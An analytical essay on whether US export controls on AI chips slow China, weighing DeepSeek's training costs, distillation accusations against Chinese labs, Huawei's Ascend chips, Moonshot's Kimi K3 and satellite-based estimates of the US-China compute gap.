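US-China talks in 2026 give some idea of how serious that harm is. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May but signed nothing on AI. In September, *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) said that neither country was ready to slow down but they had plenty to discuss. Officials held a first AI dialogue that month, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. Before meeting Xi in Washington, he said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two leaders nonetheless agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

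Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said both leaders accepted that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Thorbecke argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

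Washington issued the rule on remote access to chips on the day Trump left for Asia, only days before he met Xi (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes fresh friction over the chip limits but also a warm meeting. The new controls didn't stop the two leaders from talking about AI safety. They may still have weakened the result, since either side gives up much less by making a promise about human involvement in military operations than it would by accepting a limit on training. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

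### Commercial interests

Nvidia makes money from every chip it sells to China, so it has an obvious financial interest in looser controls. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November and finance chief Colette Kress replaced him on an interim basis, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Huang had faced questions about his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, the company under investigation. He was no longer running Nvidia when he testified about smuggling in December.

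Anthropic's interests are more mixed. It competes with Chinese labs, and controls make it harder for those labs to train good models and run them cheaply. It also needs chips, so it could benefit if fewer went to China. But it uses Nvidia's chips and has agreed to take Nvidia's investment. Attacking the business of a supplier and investor carries some risk, so Anthropic's position is harder to explain by self-interest alone.

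These interests are a reason to check what both companies say, but they don't make it false. If Nvidia would call its sales to China harmless whether or not they were, its saying so is not evidence either way. China ordered few H200s, which makes the dependence argument look weak no matter who makes it. Anthropic's claim that controls preserve an American lead also needs to be checked against what Chinese labs have built.

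Huang's admission about smuggling and Transformer's criticism of Amodei deserve more weight because each goes against the speaker's interest. In Transformer's case, the outlet discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic.

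## What DeepSeek's models show about whether the controls work

In late 2024 DeepSeek trained a model that came close to the best American ones, using 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US rules. Both supporters and opponents of the controls have cited the model as evidence for their position.

### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek released the model, V3, in December 2024. It is a "mixture of experts", a model whose parameters are divided into many groups, only a few of which process any one token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which makes it far cheaper to train than its size suggests. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates it level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

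DeepSeek then released R1 in January 2025, after training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%.

DeepSeek's famous cost figure of $5.576 million is for V3. DeepSeek calculated it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying 2.788 million H800 GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went to the main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens.

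So the figure is the rent for one successful run. Bank of America called it "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. It also leaves out R1's extra training and the price of the chips. At the $23,500 that Anthropic gives for an H100, a cluster of that size would cost about $48 million.

The figure is believable, though, as the price of one run. At six operations per token for each of the 37 billion parameters in use, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in the reported time, each H800 had to sustain about a third of an H100's peak speed, which is ordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million chip-hours from its own formulas, close to what DeepSeek reported.

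*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s to train, with results similar to or worse than V3's. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took. Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters for every token, all 405 billion of them, so V3's mixture-of-experts design could account for nearly all of the saving.

### Scarcity or the normal trend

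Two opposing readings of DeepSeek's models appeared on 29 January 2025. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up. It reasoned that DeepSeek's engineers couldn't simply add more hardware, so they found ways to train with less, which engineers with unlimited chips feel little pressure to do. It expected China to have both the hardware and the efficient methods once it can make its own advanced chips. Brookings noted that this argument depends on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. It also identified the black market in chips and remote rental as older weaknesses in the policy.

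Amodei argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly what people should have expected. AI companies keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about four each year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" and was trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost, an estimate he called generous to V3.

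Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost, so the $30 million below is only an illustration. The table shows what a model of the same quality would cost later, then halves that cost because Amodei considered V3 weaker. DeepSeek's figure for V3 was $5.6 million.

| Starting from an illustrative $30 million | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall fourfold a year | $10.6 million | $7.5 million |
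| The same, halved for V3's lower quality | $5.3 million | $3.8 million |
| Costs fall 1.68-fold a year | $20.3 million | $17.9 million |
| The same, halved for V3's lower quality | $10.2 million | $8.9 million |

Under Amodei's assumptions, V3 cost what the trend predicts or slightly more. But the fourfold rate is his guess. The 1.68 rate comes from a paper his team published in 2020, and he thought progress had sped up a lot since then. At the older rate, V3 looks cheaper than the trend. It also looks cheaper if Sonnet cost $50 million, which is consistent with "a few $10M's", or if V3 was as good as Sonnet.

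Still, V3 beats the trend by less than a factor of two at the fourfold rate, without any discount for quality, and by less than a factor of four at the slow rate. The headlines compared $6 million with billions, a gap of several hundredfold. Most of that gap came from comparing the cost of renting chips for one training run with whole companies' budgets, so Amodei is right about the main point even if his trend line is rough.

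The trend alone doesn't refute Brookings, because scarcity could be one reason DeepSeek kept up with it. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, but nobody can test what DeepSeek would have done in 2024 with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the obstacle, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek also published its methods, and Amodei expected American labs to adopt whatever they hadn't already discovered. If they did, any efficiency gains that scarcity produced also lowered American labs' training costs.

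Efficiency can also make chips more valuable. Suppose a new method halves the computation a model needs. A lab with $10 million can then train a model that used to cost $20 million, and a lab with $1 billion can train one that used to cost $2 billion. The richer lab still has a hundred times as much to spend, and both have a reason to buy more chips because each chip now does more. Amodei expected companies to spend the whole saving on smarter models.

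This works as an argument about who is ahead, but not about a particular dangerous ability, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls fourfold a year and a small lab can soon afford it. Chip controls can delay a Chinese lab from reaching that level, but they are a poor way to stop it permanently.

### The chips DeepSeek had

Amodei's essay cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion. DeepSeek's own figure of 2,048 chips covers only the training of V3, so the two numbers are compatible. If the report is right, DeepSeek was much better equipped than the $5.6 million it reported for training V3 suggested. Amodei said nobody could be certain the report was true, and Brookings called suggestions of extra compute unsubstantiated.

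The types of chips DeepSeek had matter as much as the total number. Amodei had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but in the essay he corrected this to a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. H100s were never legal to sell to China, so any that DeepSeek owned were probably smuggled. H800s were legal until the October 2023 rule, and H20s were still legal when he wrote the essay. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls, which would be hard to reconcile with a large stock of H100s.

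DeepSeek trained V3 about a year after the H800 ban, most likely on chips it had bought before the ban. A sales ban doesn't remove chips already in a data centre, and a good chip stays useful for years. V3 is therefore fair evidence against the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, but very weak evidence about the 2023 rule, which banned it.

In defending the controls, Amodei argued that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American labs, with perhaps a half or a third as many as the largest of them. If so, the controls had achieved little by the end of 2024. His case rested on a forecast that the next generation of models would need millions of chips, and on the claim that a country can smuggle tens of thousands but not millions. In January 2025 it was reasonable to say that it was too early to tell whether the controls worked, but that answer gets weaker every year, and the H800 ban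 is now more than three years old.

### Distillation

A model's quality is a less reliable guide to its developer's chip access if the model learned from another company's model. A lab can distil a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, or by having the stronger one grade its model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Either way, the lab gets some of the benefit of compute that another company paid for.

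In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

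The charge does not explain V3 or R1. Anthropic didn't connect the DeepSeek exchanges to a particular model, and in his essay Amodei had accepted DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3. The charge matters for later models, whose good results could now come from clever engineering, hidden chips or copied answers.

Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because doing it at scale takes advanced chips. This argument is only partly convincing. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, a guess for illustration, the 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Training on that much text takes little compute. Reinforcement learning takes more, because the lab's own model has to produce many attempts. But if distillation reduces the compute a lab needs, it mainly helps the lab get around chip controls,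 and limits on who can use American models address it more directly.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

By 2026 DeepSeek was relying much more on Chinese hardware. In April it released a preview of V4, optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that Ascends had done some of the training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, examined which part of the training they did. In a leaked conversation with investors, Liang said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham concluded that that many chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later training, but found no proof that Huawei chips had done V4's pre-training, the expensive stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens.

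The evidence on inference is firmer. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). DeepSeek says the system already handles large-scale user traffic and produces about 138 tokens a second for each user. Prompts average 98,440 tokens, and replies typically start in 277 milliseconds (凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026)). Replies start this quickly because the system had already stored its work on 97% of the prompt text and had to process only about 2,800 new tokens each time. Even so, this is a fast commercial service running on chips that the US can't cut off through export controls.

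Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's in inference than in training, because inference depends more on how fast a chip reads memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. The H20 was useful for the same reason. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300s does the inference work of three to five Ascends but the training work of eight to ten.

Meituan, best known for food delivery, has nonetheless trained a large model, LongCat 2.0, on Chinese chips. It says it used more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham puts the run at about 10²⁵ operations, three times V3's, and finds Meituan's account technically sound. LongCat's performance is well below the frontier. But a Chinese company could now train a model larger than V3 without any Nvidia chips, so the controls can't prevent a model of that class.

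Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek still "cannot buy the compute it needs" and will probably run mainly on Huawei's system by 2027 or 2028. Huawei is also short of AI chips and dropped plans to sell them worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded what it could make, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

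### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, looked like a bigger problem for supporters of the controls than any DeepSeek model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model at the time, and beat Claude Fable 5 on a leaderboard for web programming. James (2026) reports in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3* that Moonshot's disclosures pointed to export-grade Nvidia chips and a second, unnamed supplier.

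A week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, offered a different explanation. He said Moonshot had obtained servers with banned GB300 chips and used more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and noted the lack of evidence. Xian's defence is weak because Anthropic already had customers using Fable when Washington suspended access on 12 June, and a lab can distil answers into a model in its last weeks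 of training without starting again. But this shows only that Moonshot may have had the opportunity to distil Fable, and Kratsios published no proof that it did.

In November, Bloomberg obtained documents showing a Moonshot deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes them (Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the deal covered 256 chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory pre-train a model like K3 in five days. At that rate, 256 chips would need more than two and a half years. If the documents are genuine, they show a breach of the controls, but not how Moonshot trained K3. Moonshot was also reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe that month (Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).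 Renting chips there was legal until the remote-access rule later in November.

K3 is therefore poor evidence for either side. If Moonshot trained it on lawful chips, the controls allow near-frontier work. If Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand, enforcement and the rules on renting chips failed, and Moonshot's effort to use those chips would suggest that good chips still matter a great deal.

### The measured gap in compute

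Counting chips avoids some of these problems. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a November study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much heat those could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers could draw. They inferred from Huawei's sales figures which chips were likely inside.

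Horinger's estimated computing power is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and the top of the range is about 12%. Horinger still has roughly 40 times the processing power of the cluster that trained V3. It can therefore be cited as evidence that the controls work, because it is far smaller than the largest American site, or that they don't, because it has far more compute than DeepSeek needed in 2024.

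*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each about a seventh as powerful. It puts the gap in total computing power at about 25-fold, as Anthropic's May paper did. It expects Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. This is better evidence for controls on those machines than for controls on chips.

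The gap between the two countries as a whole is smaller, because China also has Nvidia chips and other domestic suppliers. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang says the United States has about seven times China's compute and that its labs are six to nine months ahead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the compute ratio at nine to one.

American labs' large lead in compute has produced a fairly small lead in models. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, a lab with a seventh to a ninth of the compute should trail by 17 to 19 months. Chinese labs trail by about half that. Distillation, published research and uncounted chips abroad could each explain part of the difference. So could the way labs divide their chips, because American companies use many of theirs to serve customers.

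RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, which was too optimistic about China. But it also argued that total compute would matter more than whether the models matched. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, for more businesses and more research. By that measure, the controls could be working even if the two countries' best models were equally good.

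### Evidence that would count against each reading

If Amodei's reading is right, the American lead will grow as training runs outgrow the chips China can get. A lead that stayed under nine months through 2027, with the compute ratio still at seven or more, would be strong evidence against his reading. So would a frontier model that a Chinese lab pre-trained entirely on Chinese chips, provided that outsiders could rule out large-scale distillation. LongCat was pre-trained entirely on Chinese chips, but it is not a frontier model. Proof that Moonshot trained K3 on smuggled chips would weaken the claim that enforcement can work, but not the claim that compute matters.

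Brookings' reading would be weaker if the lead widened to a year or two despite what Chinese engineers had learned about efficiency. It would also be weaker if American labs with plenty of chips were improving their methods just as fast, because scarcity would then have given China no special advantage. Some evidence already counts against Brookings' stronger claim that the controls speed up China's progress. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026), who also works at Brookings, told a House committee in April that the controls and a lack of capital were constraining Chinese labs, whose models trailed by several months or more.

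The answer may come sooner from the supply of memory than from either of these. AI chips need especially fast memory, and a shortage of it limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. If the factories expand much faster than Epoch expects, Chinese labs could get large numbers of chips that US rules on chip sales don't cover. If they expand more slowly, DeepSeek will still be short of compute in 2028, however efficient its models are.
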